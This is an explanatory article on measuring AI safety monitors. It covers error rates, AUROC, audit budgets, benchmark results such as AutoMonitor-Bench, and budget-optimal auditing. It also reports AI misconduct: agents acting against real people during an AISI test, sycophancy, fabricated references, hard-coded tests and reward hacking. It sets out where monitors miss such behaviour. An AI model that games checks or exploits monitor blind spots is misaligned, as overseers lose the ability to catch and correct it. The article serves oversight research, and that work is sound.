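# Evaluation metrics for AI safety monitors: missed failures, review budgets and severe cases

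## What a safety monitor does and how its errors are counted

A safety monitor is a system that reads another AI's outputs and actions and flags any that look harmful. Many monitors are themselves language models that follow written instructions about what to look for. Developers use monitors on chatbots and on agents, which are language models that run in a loop and act through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. Developers cannot yet guarantee that an agent will behave as they intend, so they want a monitor to catch it when it does not.

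Measuring how well a monitor does this is difficult because harmful outputs are rare, often a few in many thousands, and people have time to check only a small part of what an AI produces. These two facts make the most familiar measure of a classifier, the share of its verdicts that are correct, close to useless.

### What a monitor reads and returns

A language-model monitor may read an agent's actions (its tool calls and outputs), its chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before acting), or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperformed those that saw only the actions. Some developers also monitor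 a model's internal numerical state. The lowest layer of OpenAI's internal system consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers that work on this state, and a model-based reviewer sits above them, according to the company's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe a monitor by three design choices. The "view" is the part of the transcript that the monitor receives, which may be only the latest message or everything so far. The "cadence" is when the monitor gives a judgement, for instance after every message or only after the agent's own. The scoring function turns the view into a suspicion score, a number that is higher when harm is more likely.

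In most of their tests, that score runs from 1 to 10 and is the average of five separate answers from the same model. Guard models, which are classifiers trained specifically to label text safe or unsafe, give a probability instead. Other monitors return only a verdict. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the monitor a task and another model's solution to it, and the monitor answers yes or no to whether there was misbehaviour. In one version, it must also quote part of the solution as evidence. A bare verdict is easy to act on, but a reviewer can't tell from two "yes" answers which case to open first.

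### Blocking an action and reviewing it later

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists an automated safeguard and a human review as two things that can follow when a monitor flags something. A blocking monitor stops an agent's action before it takes effect, while a reviewing monitor lets the action through and queues the transcript for someone to read. Developers tend to treat the two as different tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards and monitoring separately, and *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) leaves out blocking and covers only whether anyone would notice a misbehaving agent.

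Blocking can prevent irreversible harm, such as data theft. But it has to be fast, and its false alarms are more disruptive because they halt legitimate work, whereas a false alarm in a review queue only takes up a few minutes of someone's time.

Timing therefore matters for a blocking monitor, and a plain count of catches doesn't measure it. Pramod and colleagues marked a "harm window" in each harmful transcript, from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it carries out the overall goal, and gave credit only when the first flag fell inside the window. One part of their benchmark covers decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that look innocent one at a time. When set to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts, most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of the harmful ones at some point. Only 14% to 50% of the harmful transcripts got their first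 flag inside the window. Almost all the shortfall came from flags that were too early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm in themselves. An early flag matters little to a reviewer who reads the transcript the next day, but in a blocking monitor it stops the user's agent before the agent has done anything wrong.

By late 2026, the leading developers routinely use monitors of this kind. Typically, one frontier AI agent reviews another's actions and reasoning text, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). monika_j and Hobbhahn describe AI monitors, often built from the developer's own internal models, as the main oversight of the agents that AI companies run internally. Evaluators have adopted them too. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took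 unsanctioned action against real people. AISI then paused its riskiest evaluations and added real-time monitoring before it resumed most of its testing.

### Four outcomes and five rates

Each decision the monitor makes has one of four results. A true positive (TP) is a harmful output that the monitor flags, and a false negative (FN) is a harmful output that it lets pass. A false positive (FP) is a harmless output that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless output that it lets pass. The usual rates are ratios of these four counts.

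If an AI produces 100,000 outputs in a day and 20 are harmful, the base rate, which is the share of all outputs that are truly harmful, is 0.02%. Suppose two monitors check these outputs. The silent monitor flags nothing. The working monitor flags 80% of harmful outputs and 1% of harmless ones, so it catches 16 of the 20 harmful outputs and also flags about 1,000 of the 99,980 harmless ones.

| Measure | Formula | Silent monitor | Working monitor |
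|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate (false negative rate) | FN / (TP + FN) | 20 / 20 = 100% | 4 / 20 = 20% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0 / 20 = 0% | 16 / 20 = 80% |
| False alarm rate (false positive rate) | FP / (FP + TN) | 0 / 99,980 = 0% | 1,000 / 99,980 = 1.0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined, no flags | 16 / 1,016 = 1.6% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all outputs | 99,980 / 100,000 = 99.98% | 98,996 / 100,000 = 99.0% |

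Miss rate and recall always add up to one. Yang and colleagues build their benchmark on the miss rate and the false alarm rate because the two errors have different consequences. Each miss leaves a potential harm undetected, while each false alarm triggers a needless intervention or takes up human overseers' attention. Neither rate reflects severity. A mildly biased answer and a deleted database each count as one miss, so some evaluators separately report critical-failure coverage, the share of the gravest failures in a test set that the monitor flags at the threshold used in practice.

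### Why accuracy ranks the useless monitor first

By accuracy, the silent monitor wins, 99.98% to 99.0%. It has caught nothing. The reason becomes clear if one writes accuracy in terms of the two error rates:

accuracy = 1 − (base rate × miss rate) − ((1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

With a base rate of 0.02%, accuracy weights the miss rate by 0.0002 and the false alarm rate by 0.9998, a ratio of about 1 to 5,000. Cutting the miss rate from 100% to 20% raises accuracy by 0.016 percentage points, but the 1% false alarm rate that comes with it lowers accuracy by about 1 percentage point.

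A monitor is more accurate than one that never flags anything only if it produces more true positives than false positives, meaning its precision exceeds 50%. The working monitor catches 16 harmful outputs, so to meet this standard it could raise at most 15 false alarms among 99,980 harmless outputs, a false alarm rate of 0.015%. Few people responsible for safety would insist on that limit. Reading 1,016 transcripts to find 16 real failures may be an excellent use of a day, depending on what the failures are.

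Precision has a different weakness. It changes with the base rate even when the monitor stays the same. On a benchmark in which half the outputs are harmful, the working monitor's precision rises from 1.6% to 98.8% with no change in its recall or false alarm rate. Its F1 score, a common summary measure that is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, rises from 0.03 to 0.88. Pramod and colleagues reject F1 because benchmark makers set the share of harmful transcripts far above anything in deployment, so a benchmark F1 score is a poor guide to how the monitor will behave in use.

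Real base rates can be very low. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI ran a monitor over its internal coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of trajectories (full records of one agent's run). About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation set off an alert at the highest level. Even if there were only ten million trajectories, that is one moderate alert per ten thousand.

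Alerts are an imperfect guide to the base rate because they leave out whatever the monitor missed. In its work on models that cheat in evaluations, AISI treats its monitor's counts as lower bounds. Its researchers estimated the monitor's miss rate on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, but those examples may be the ones that were easiest to notice. The same caution applies to OpenAI's report that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, since that shows 100% recall only on failures somebody had already noticed.

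### Thresholds, the ROC curve and AUROC

A monitor that returns a suspicion score needs a threshold, the score at or above which it flags an output. Raising the threshold can only remove flags, so recall and the false alarm rate each fall or stay the same. Lowering it makes each rise or stay the same. Because recall depends on the threshold, a claim of "80% recall" means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

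The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all these pairs at once. It plots recall on the vertical axis against the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. A good monitor's curve rises steeply at the left edge, where the monitor catches many harmful outputs with few false alarms, while random scores give a straight diagonal line.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) summarizes the curve in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful output scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUROC compares harmful outputs with harmless ones pair by pair, it doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it far better than accuracy for testing whether a monitor can tell the two apart at all.

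Pramod and colleagues used it in a test of prompt injection, in which a malicious instruction reaches the agent inside a tool's result, such as an email. A monitor that judged the intent of the tasks in the whole conversation had an AUROC of 0.52, hardly better than chance. A version that saw the same conversation but judged the agent's current action reached 0.985. The harmless transcripts in this test also contain the malicious instruction, but the agent declines to follow it, so only the agent's conduct distinguishes them from the harmful ones.

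AUROC is a poor guide, however, to what happens when reviewers can read very little. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove an exact version of this complaint. Suppose people review the most suspicious fraction of all outputs, and let that fraction run from nothing to everything. Then

average recall over all fractions = (base rate / 2) + (1 − base rate) × AUROC

When harm is rare, the right-hand side is nearly equal to AUROC. So AUROC is an average over every possible amount of reviewing, and it gives a plan to review around 80% of outputs, which nobody does, the same weight as a plan to review around 5%.

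In the daily example, a monitor could have an AUROC of 0.99 even though people who read its 200 highest-scoring outputs would find no harmful ones. This would happen if the monitor gave its 1,000 highest scores to harmless outputs, ranked all 20 harmful ones immediately below, and put everything else beneath them. Each harmful output would then outscore 98,980 of the 99,980 harmless ones, or about 99%.

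Real monitors with similar AUROCs can also differ in recall at low false alarm rates, though less extremely. On decomposition attacks, two of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested had AUROCs of 0.904 and 0.911, but at a false alarm rate of at most 10%, one had a recall of 78% and the other 94%. Gulati and Wunder studied the same ranking task with wrong answers to mathematics problems instead of harmful conduct. They compared a language model's own confidence that an answer was right with a probe on the model's internal activations. For one model on grade-school problems, they could not establish a difference in AUROC, but with 5% of answers under review, the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. One remedy is partial AUROC, which restricts the area to low false alarm rates. Another is to report recall at the operating point that the deployment will use.

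### How an audit budget sets the threshold

An organisation's audit budget is the amount of checking it can do. Suppose its reviewers can read 200 outputs a day, but the working monitor, at its 1% false alarm rate, flags 1,016. If they pick 200 of these at random, they will read about three of the 16 harmful ones, so the effective recall falls from 80% to roughly 16%.

They do better to raise the threshold until only about 200 outputs clear it. Nearly all of those will be harmless, so the false alarm rate has to fall to about 0.2% (200 out of 99,980). The recall that matters is the recall at this new threshold. It can't exceed the earlier 80%, since a stricter threshold cannot catch anything that a looser one missed, but it may be lower. If it is 50%, the reviewers get 10 harmful outputs and 190 harmless ones. Precision is then 5%, three times the earlier figure, but the monitor misses the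 other 10 harmful outputs.

Whether a monitor can reach such a threshold depends on how finely it scores. A scale of 1 to 10 allows only a few thresholds, and if 1% of harmless outputs receive the top score, none of them yields a false alarm rate of 0.2%. Pramod and colleagues had this problem with the monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation. On prompt injection, its lowest false alarm rate, short of never flagging anything, was 63%, so it had no usable setting under their 10% budget.

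Measuring performance at a strict threshold also takes a lot of data. In a sample of 1,000 harmless outputs, a false alarm rate of 0.2% is two outputs, so one more or one fewer changes the estimate by half. Recall is estimated from harmful examples, which are even scarcer. If a monitor catches 16 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 56% to 94%. Choosing the threshold on the same examples used to report results also overstates the monitor's performance. When Pramod and colleagues set thresholds beforehand on separate harmless transcripts, the share of decomposition attacks that their main model flagged inside the harm window fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

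A monitor's false alarm rate depends on whether messages or whole runs are counted. If the rate is 0.2% per message, an agent's run has 50 messages, and a single flag sends the whole run to review, then about 9.5% of harmless runs will go to the review queue, assuming the errors are independent.

Researchers state audit budgets in two ways. Pramod and colleagues define theirs as a share of harmless outputs. A developer runs the monitor on traffic known to be harmless, finds the threshold that flags the permitted share, and keeps that threshold. The false alarm rate then stays the same regardless of how much misuse occurs. Gulati and Wunder fix the number of reviews instead. They rank all the outputs and review that many of the most suspicious, breaking ties at random, so only the order of the scores matters. (Some studies also count the cost of running the monitors against the budget.) When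 harm is rare, the two definitions nearly coincide because almost everything in the review queue is harmless. In the daily example, 200 reviews with 10 real catches correspond to a false alarm rate of 0.19%.

A fixed threshold and a fixed number of reviews give different results when conditions change. If traffic triples to 300,000 outputs a day, a threshold set at a 0.2% false alarm rate sends 600 harmless outputs a day to reviewers who can read 200. Reading only the 200 highest scores keeps the workload constant, but the effective false alarm rate drops below 0.07%, and recall will probably drop with it. If one agent goes badly wrong and produces 2,000 harmful outputs in a day, the fixed number lets reviewers see at most a tenth of them, even with a perfect monitor. With the fixed threshold, the monitor flags them at its usual recall and the queue overflows, but the staff can at least see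 that something has happened. A blocking monitor has to use a fixed threshold, because it must decide on each action before the day's outputs can be ranked.

Whether a budget is a share of harmless outputs or of all outputs matters most when reading benchmark results. On a test of 1,000 outputs, half of them harmful, a budget of 10% of harmless outputs allows 50 false alarms, and the monitor could still catch all 500 harmful outputs. If the budget is 10% of all outputs, only 100 can be reviewed, so recall cannot exceed 20%.

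## AutoMonitor-Bench: misses and false alarms across 22 models

AutoMonitor-Bench, which Yang and colleagues released in January 2026, reports miss rates and false alarm rates separately for 22 language models acting as monitors. Twelve of the models are proprietary, and ten have weights that anyone can download. All date from 2025 or earlier. Most cost less than $10 per million output tokens, because monitors have to read too much for expensive models to be practical. The test set has 3,010 samples, half of them harmful.

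### Matched pairs

Each sample is a task and a model's solution to it, sometimes including the model's reasoning. Every task has one harmful and one harmless solution, and the benchmark contains 1,505 of these pairs in three categories.

Safety and permission violations (1,172 samples), such as complying with a harmful request or writing insecure code, are the most overt. Most of these samples come from an existing dataset that has a secure and an insecure program for each task. The rest come from a public collection of paired chatbot answers in which people marked the better one.

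In the sycophancy and bias category (962 samples), a model gives up a correct answer because a cue in the prompt favours a wrong one. Yang and colleagues added such cues, such as a user's opinion or a line of metadata, to questions with known answers, from grade-school arithmetic to graduate-level science. They kept a question only if the same model answered correctly without the cue and switched to the wrong answer with it.

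Specification gaming (876 samples) means exploiting a loophole in how a task is judged instead of doing the task. In one example, the model is asked for academic references, is told that nobody will check them, and makes some up. The researchers planted the loopholes and counted a response as gaming only if two reviewers agreed.

Pairing prevents a monitor from scoring well by reacting only to the task. If the harmful samples were all difficult security tasks and the harmless ones all simple arithmetic, a monitor could score highly by flagging anything about security. The two samples in a pair have the same subject and difficulty, so a monitor that reacts only to the task gives both the same verdict. Its miss rate and false alarm rate then add up to 100%, as they would if it flagged at random.

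Every sycophantic sample ends in a wrong answer, so a monitor that can solve the problem could catch the sample by checking the answer, without noticing the cue's influence. The better of two replies to a harmful request may still be harmful, so some of the "false alarms" on the chatbot samples may be correct.

Pramod and colleagues built closer matches for agent transcripts. They cut off harmful transcripts at or after the agent's first harmful commitment and wrote new endings in which the agent refuses. Each of the resulting 1,644 "refusal twins" is identical to a harmful transcript up to the cut.

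All of these are constructed test cases. *MALT* (2025), a dataset from the AI evaluation organisation METR, also includes transcripts in which agents misbehaved without being prompted to. Yang and colleagues constructed their samples because it is often impossible to tell whether a natural failure was gaming or incompetence. They present the samples as a complement to searching for natural cases.

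### What the monitors missed and what they flagged wrongly

GPT-5-Mini had the lowest miss rate, below 10%, and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B had the highest, at about 70%. The ranking by false alarms is very different. GPT-5-Mini ranks 19th of 22, and GPT-oss-120b, which ranks 19th on misses, had the fewest false alarms. Two Llama models had the most.

Yang and colleagues give exact rates by category for four monitors. In the table below, each arrow goes from the percentage when the monitor returns only a verdict to the percentage when it must also quote evidence.

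| Category and rate (%) | Gemini-2.5-Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-14B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations: misses | 6 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 14 → 4 | 49 → 46 |
| Safety violations: false alarms | 40 → 66 | 47 → 69 | 52 → 47 | 29 → 37 |
| Sycophancy: misses | 24 → 17 | 33 → 37 | 49 → 41 | 29 → 11 |
| Sycophancy: false alarms | 18 → 36 | 21 → 15 | 14 → 11 | 25 → 55 |
| Gaming: misses | 21 → 5 | 10 → 3 | 38 → 22 | 18 → 5 |
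| Gaming: false alarms | 55 → 75 | 65 → 74 | 47 → 48 | 50 → 68 |
| Overall: misses | 15 → 7 | 17 → 13 | 30 → 20 | 36 → 25 |
| Overall: false alarms | 36 → 58 | 41 → 53 | 39 → 36 | 32 → 50 |

Gemini-2.5-Flash ranks second of the 22 models on misses, and Qwen3-14B is close to the middle on both misses and false alarms. With the plain prompt, three of the four monitors catch nearly all the overt violations but miss between a quarter and a half of the sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini misses more of the overt violations than of the sycophancy. On gaming, all four flag about half or more of the harmless solutions.

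The rankings deserve some caution. They put GPT-4o-mini fourth on misses and Qwen3-14B twelfth, but in the table GPT-4o-mini has a higher overall miss rate than Qwen3-14B under both prompts.

Across all 22 monitors, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate have a correlation of −0.54, so monitors that miss less tend to raise more false alarms. On the fitted line, a miss rate ten percentage points lower goes with a false-alarm rate about four points higher. With only 22 monitors, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, roughly −0.78 to −0.15.

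Yang and colleagues read this as a trade-off between safety and usefulness. A single monitor with an adjustable threshold certainly faces that trade-off. Across different monitors, though, the correlation depends on both how readily each one flags and how well it can tell harmful from harmless. Differences in readiness alone would make the correlation strongly negative, while differences in ability alone would make it positive, since better monitors would make fewer errors of both kinds. A value of −0.54 suggests that readiness varies a lot, but ability varies too. Gemini-2.5-Flash ranks ahead of four other monitors on both rates, so it is a better choice than any of those four on error rates alone.

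### Asking the monitor for evidence

Making the monitor quote evidence reduced misses in 11 of the 12 category comparisons in the table and raised false alarms in nine.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between categories to how easily the misbehaviour can be quoted. An overt violation usually has an identifiable passage, such as the line that makes a program insecure. A monitor that searches for such passages will find that line, but it will also flag suspicious-looking lines in harmless solutions. Sycophancy is harder to quote because a model may mention a hint and then move gradually towards it over many sentences, none of which is plainly wrong. Across the 22 monitors, sycophancy misses therefore stayed high and false alarms stayed low under either prompt. GPT-4o-mini doesn't fit this explanation, since its sycophancy misses fell from 29% to 11% while its misses on overt violations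 barely changed.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from quoting, because the evidence prompt makes other changes too. It broadens the target to anything that could degrade safety or reliability, tells the monitor to be conservative, and requires the verdict before the quotations. A model that doesn't reason beforehand therefore commits to a verdict before looking for evidence to support it.

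The order in which a monitor quotes evidence and makes its judgment may matter a good deal. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) added irrelevant details to prompts, found cases where a detail had changed a model's choice, and asked a monitor whether the model's reasoning showed the detail's influence. One version of their monitor had to quote every relevant passage first and then judge from the quotations alone, answering no if there were none. Detection fell from 16% to 4% for passing remarks that swayed a choice between two options, and from 93% to 79% for remarks that swayed a choice of programming library.

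Their results also support the idea that diffuse influence leaves a monitor little text to quote. On the two-option choices, five monitor set-ups together caught only 27% of cases, even when a flag from any one of them counted.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding a few labelled examples to the prompt, and concluded that prompts mostly shift a monitor along the trade-off between misses and false alarms without making it more reliable. That fits three of the four monitors, but with the evidence prompt, Qwen3-14B's overall misses fell from 30% to 20% and its false alarms also fell slightly. So a prompt can improve a monitor on a given test, though the gain may not last on new data.

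### Training a small monitor

Yang and colleagues then asked whether training on misbehaviour that is easy to produce would help a monitor catch subtler kinds. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 153,581 labelled samples of safety violations and sycophancy. The training set contained no specification gaming.

Training cut the miss rate on insecure code, which it covered, from 59% to zero and the false alarm rate from 29% to 2%. But the miss rate on gaming in code, which the training didn't cover, rose from 49% to 70%. A version trained only on insecure code missed 86% of the gaming. A version trained only on sycophantic question-answering missed 7%, but it flagged almost everything, including 89% of the harmless solutions.

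This is probably because the monitors learned what particular violations look like. A program that games its tests by hard-coding the expected answers can be secure, so a monitor that has learned to look for insecure lines finds nothing wrong. Repeating the training with a larger, 8-billion-parameter model didn't fix this, and its miss rate on gaming in code rose from 43% to 78%.

The miss rate alone makes the result look worse than it is. On gaming in code, the false alarm rate of the 4-billion-parameter model trained on everything also fell, from 35% to 7%, because the model had become much less ready to flag. If 30% of the outputs it let through were also flagged at random, its false alarm rate would rise to 35% and its recall to 51%, matching the untrained model. The extra misses are therefore no worse than one would expect from a monitor of the same ability that flags less readily.

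The trained monitor performs better at low false alarm rates. Discarding four-fifths of the untrained model's flags at random would lower its false alarm rate to 7%, but would also reduce its recall to about 10%, compared with 30% for the trained monitor. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the trained monitor caught 22% of the gaming in code with a false alarm rate of 0.7%. Discarding enough of the untrained model's flags to match that rate would leave its recall below 1%. An untrained model that gave scores might do better than one whose flags are discarded at random, but the yes-or-no verdicts aren't enough to tell.

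The same check does show a loss in the smaller version trained only on insecure code. With enough random flags added to reach a 35% false alarm rate, its recall on gaming in code is about 41%, ten points below the untrained model's. So narrow training made the monitor worse, while broad training mainly made it stricter about what it flags, which could well be an improvement for a team with a small audit budget.

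### From a half-harmful test to real traffic

Accuracy seems a sensible measure on this benchmark only because half the samples are harmful. Gemini-2.5-Flash with the plain prompt has an accuracy of 74.5%, against 50% for a monitor that never flags anything. If one sample in 1,000 were harmful, Gemini's accuracy would be 64%, against 99.9% for the monitor that never flags anything.

Precision falls even further. At that base rate, 100 of every 100,000 outputs are harmful. Gemini-2.5-Flash would catch 85 of them but also flag about 36,000 harmless outputs. Its precision would be 0.24%, or one real failure in every 424 flags, compared with 70% on the benchmark. With the evidence prompt, it would catch eight more failures and raise about 22,000 more false alarms.

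These figures are probably too pessimistic because of how the samples are paired. Each harmless sample answers a task that also produced a harmful solution, and many of those tasks include something planted to tempt the model into misbehaving. Most ordinary traffic is more routine and should set off fewer false alarms. But even if the false alarm rate were ten times lower, precision would only be about 2.3%.

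A yes-or-no monitor has no threshold to raise, so a team that can't review every flag has to choose which ones to review at random. If reviewers could check 10% of harmless outputs, they could read about 28% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's flags, for an effective recall of 24%. The same calculation gives about 20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini and 18% for Qwen3-14B.

Those numbers don't show how the monitors would rank at a 10% review budget. If the same models gave suspicion scores, some might do far better and others hardly better, and the order could change. Yang and colleagues defend the binary format as a way to keep labels unambiguous, but labels can be binary even when the monitor returns a score, as they are in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues.

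Scores still need a separate threshold for each model. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers*, which summarises the AI safety organisation's work on monitoring, describes a test on 2,904 transcripts based on AI coding sessions with inserted failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score harshly, while Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models scored more mildly. A shared threshold, such as 7 out of 10, would therefore give these monitors different false alarm rates, so a fair comparison gives each monitor the same audit budget instead of the same threshold.

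### Single scores that combine both rates

Researchers who want a single ranking often combine the two error rates into one number, usually calculated from recall and specificity. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that the monitor doesn't flag, or one minus the false alarm rate.

balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2

g-mean² = recall × specificity

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of monitors that look for errors in reasoning, uses balanced accuracy because a monitor can get perfect recall by flagging everything and perfect specificity by flagging nothing. Either strategy scores 0.5 on balanced accuracy. When half the examples in a test are harmful, balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. For a yes-or-no monitor, balanced accuracy equals AUROC on any test.

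The other score, g-mean², comes from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the simple product above for ordinary yes-or-no monitoring. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero, and the product penalizes a gap between recall and specificity more than balanced accuracy does. A monitor with recall of 0.95 and specificity of 0.35 has a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and a g-mean² of 0.33. If both rates are 0.65, balanced accuracy stays the same but g-mean² rises to 0.42.

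A monitor can improve on one of the two scores while getting worse on the other. On gaming in code, training the 4-billion-parameter model on the full dataset raised its balanced accuracy from 0.58 to 0.62 but lowered its g-mean² from 0.33 to 0.28. Its precision at a base rate of one in 1,000 rose from 0.15% to 0.43%.

Neither score distinguishes misses from false alarms, either. A monitor with recall of 0.9 and specificity of 0.6 scores the same as one with recall of 0.6 and specificity of 0.9. Among 100,000 outputs of which 100 are harmful, the first monitor catches 90 and raises about 40,000 false alarms, while the second catches 60 and raises about 10,000. Which is better depends on how many flags people can read and how bad the extra 30 misses would be, but neither score measures workload or severity.

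There is a more complicated version of g-mean² for tests that add a cue to a prompt and check whether the monitor notices the cue's influence on the answer. Some answers would have matched the cue anyway. If a cue raises the number of matching answers from 20 in 100 to 60 in 100, it accounts for at least 40 of the 60, but nobody can tell which 40. The score described in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore requires the monitor to flag only 40 of the 60 for full recall. A monitor that flags 30 has an adjusted recall of 30/40, or 75%. The score multiplies this recall by the geometric mean of two specificities, one from prompts with the cue and one from prompts without it.

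The adjusted recall can overstate true recall. If the cue caused exactly 40 of the answers and all 30 flags were on those 40, true recall is 75%. But if 20 of the flags were on answers the cue didn't cause, true recall is only 25%. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that the adjusted figure is generally an upper bound, so a rise in it doesn't by itself establish that true recall has improved.

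Duzan and Cooper Stickland's results show that this version can hide large differences in recall and specificity. When irrelevant details swayed a model's numerical ratings, their monitor scored 0.486 if the detail was a passing remark and 0.496 if it came as an instruction that the model was told to conceal. The scores are close, but recall was 57% in the first case and 69% in the second, and specificity on prompts containing the detail was 72% and 53%. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, specificity was close to 1 for every model. Nearly all the differences in the combined score came from recall, so reporting recall alone would have lost little information.

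The definition of a correct flag can also change. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) studies models trained with a faulty reward and uses two versions of g-mean². Sometimes the monitor flags such a model on a task where it didn't cheat. The version based on cheating in the output counts this as a false alarm, while the version based on whether the model's reasoning reveals the faulty reward counts it as a success.

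Yan and colleagues tested more recent monitors, from 2026, on 11 kinds of behaviour, once with a specific description of what to look for and once with a broad one. Their results suggest that the wording of the description matters at least as much as the choice of model. On a scale of 0 to 100, the best general-purpose model, Qwen3.8-Flash, averaged 68 with specific descriptions and 55 with broad ones. On privacy leaks it dropped from 67 to 8. The plain prompt in AutoMonitor-Bench describes the target only as "misbehavior", which may account for some of its monitors' errors.

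Yan and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter monitor, which averaged 70 and 67. Their training data included reward hacking, a form of specification gaming, but the monitor scored only 18 on it with specific descriptions, behind three of the four general-purpose models. With broad descriptions, three of those four scored below 6. A monitor could get a g-mean² that low by missing nearly all the cheating or by flagging nearly all the honest work, and a team would need to know which before trying to fix it.

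## Two studies of a fixed review budget: likelihood of harm and value of review

Reviewers who can't read everything a monitor flags can start with the outputs that have the highest suspicion scores, but that order isn't always best. It also doesn't help when two monitors score the same output differently.

In *Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety*, Hua, Baskerville and colleagues (2025) asked how to choose what to review to get the most recall for a given amount of money. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) questioned whether outputs should be ranked by likelihood of error. They argued that a review is valuable only if the reviewer can change what happens next, so the riskiest output isn't always the one to read first.

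### The most recall for an average cost

Hua and colleagues start from a set of monitors whose running costs and performance the developer already knows. They look for the best protocol, which is a full set of rules for which monitors to run on an output, when to run them, and when to intervene. The intervention, or audit, may be a person reading the output or software blocking it. If P(audit | harmful) is the probability that a harmful output gets an audit, the problem is to

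maximise P(audit | harmful)

while keeping

audit cost × P(audit | harmless) + the sum over monitors of [monitor cost × P(monitor runs | harmless)]

within the budget per output.

The goal is to maximise recall within a budget that counts only the costs from harmless outputs. Harmful outputs are too rare to affect the total cost much, and leaving them out avoids penalising a protocol for catching them. When audits are the only expense, the budget is a limit on the false alarm rate. The limit applies to the average, so costs can still exceed the budget on an unusual day.

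### Reading in order of likelihood ratio

Suppose the developer has settled which monitors run and when. That determines every result an output could receive, such as a score from one monitor or a pair of scores from two. For each possible result, the method computes

likelihood ratio = P(result | harmful) / P(result | harmless)

and audits results in descending order of this ratio until the money runs out.

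Take a monitor with four possible results and a budget that allows audits of 1.4% of harmless outputs:

| Monitor result | Share of harmful outputs | Share of harmless outputs | Likelihood ratio | Audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 40% | 0.4% | 100 | All |
| High | 30% | 2.0% | 15 | Half |
| Medium | 20% | 17.6% | 1.14 | None |
| Low | 10% | 80.0% | 0.125 | None |

Auditing every "very high" output uses 0.4 percentage points of the budget. The remaining 1.0 covers a random half of the "high" outputs. Recall is 40% plus half of 30%, or 55%. On a day with 100,000 outputs, 20 of them harmful, reviewers would read about 1,411 and find 11 of the harmful ones.

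The ratio is the recall gained per unit of budget. A tenth of a percentage point of budget adds 10 points of recall when used on "very high" outputs, 1.5 on "high" outputs and 0.11 on "medium" outputs. A team that used its whole budget on "medium" outputs would have a recall of 1.6%.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, implies that this order is the best possible. Efendi, Dulek and colleagues (2026) state it in full in *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems*. The best rule is to audit every output with a ratio above some cut-off and none below it. Outputs exactly at the cut-off are audited with a fixed probability, which the team sets to use up the budget. Here the cut-off is 15 and the probability is one half. Without the random choice, the team would have to stop at a recall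 of 40% with most of its budget unused, or exceed it by reading all the "high" outputs.

The proof is short. Compare the ratio rule with any rival that stays within the budget. The ratio rule audits at least as large a share as the rival of every result with a ratio above 15, and at most as large a share of every result below 15. So for each result,

(share audited by the ratio rule − share audited by the rival) × (P(result | harmful) − 15 × P(result | harmless)) ≥ 0

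since the two factors never have opposite signs. Adding this up over all the results gives

recall of the ratio rule − recall of the rival ≥ 15 × (false alarm rate of the ratio rule − false alarm rate of the rival)

The ratio rule uses the whole budget, so its false alarm rate is at least as high as the rival rule's. The right-hand side is therefore zero or more, which means the rival rule can't have higher recall.

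Ranking outputs by likelihood ratio gives the same order as ranking them by probability of harm, whatever the base rate, because the odds that an output is harmful equal the odds before monitoring multiplied by the ratio. The base rate does affect whether the budget is the right size. If 20 in 100,000 outputs are harmful, about one in 51 "very high" outputs is harmful, and about one in 334 "high" ones. A developer who thinks catching a harmful output is worth 500 reviews should therefore read the rest of the "high" outputs, while one who thinks it is worth 100 should read only the "very high" ones.

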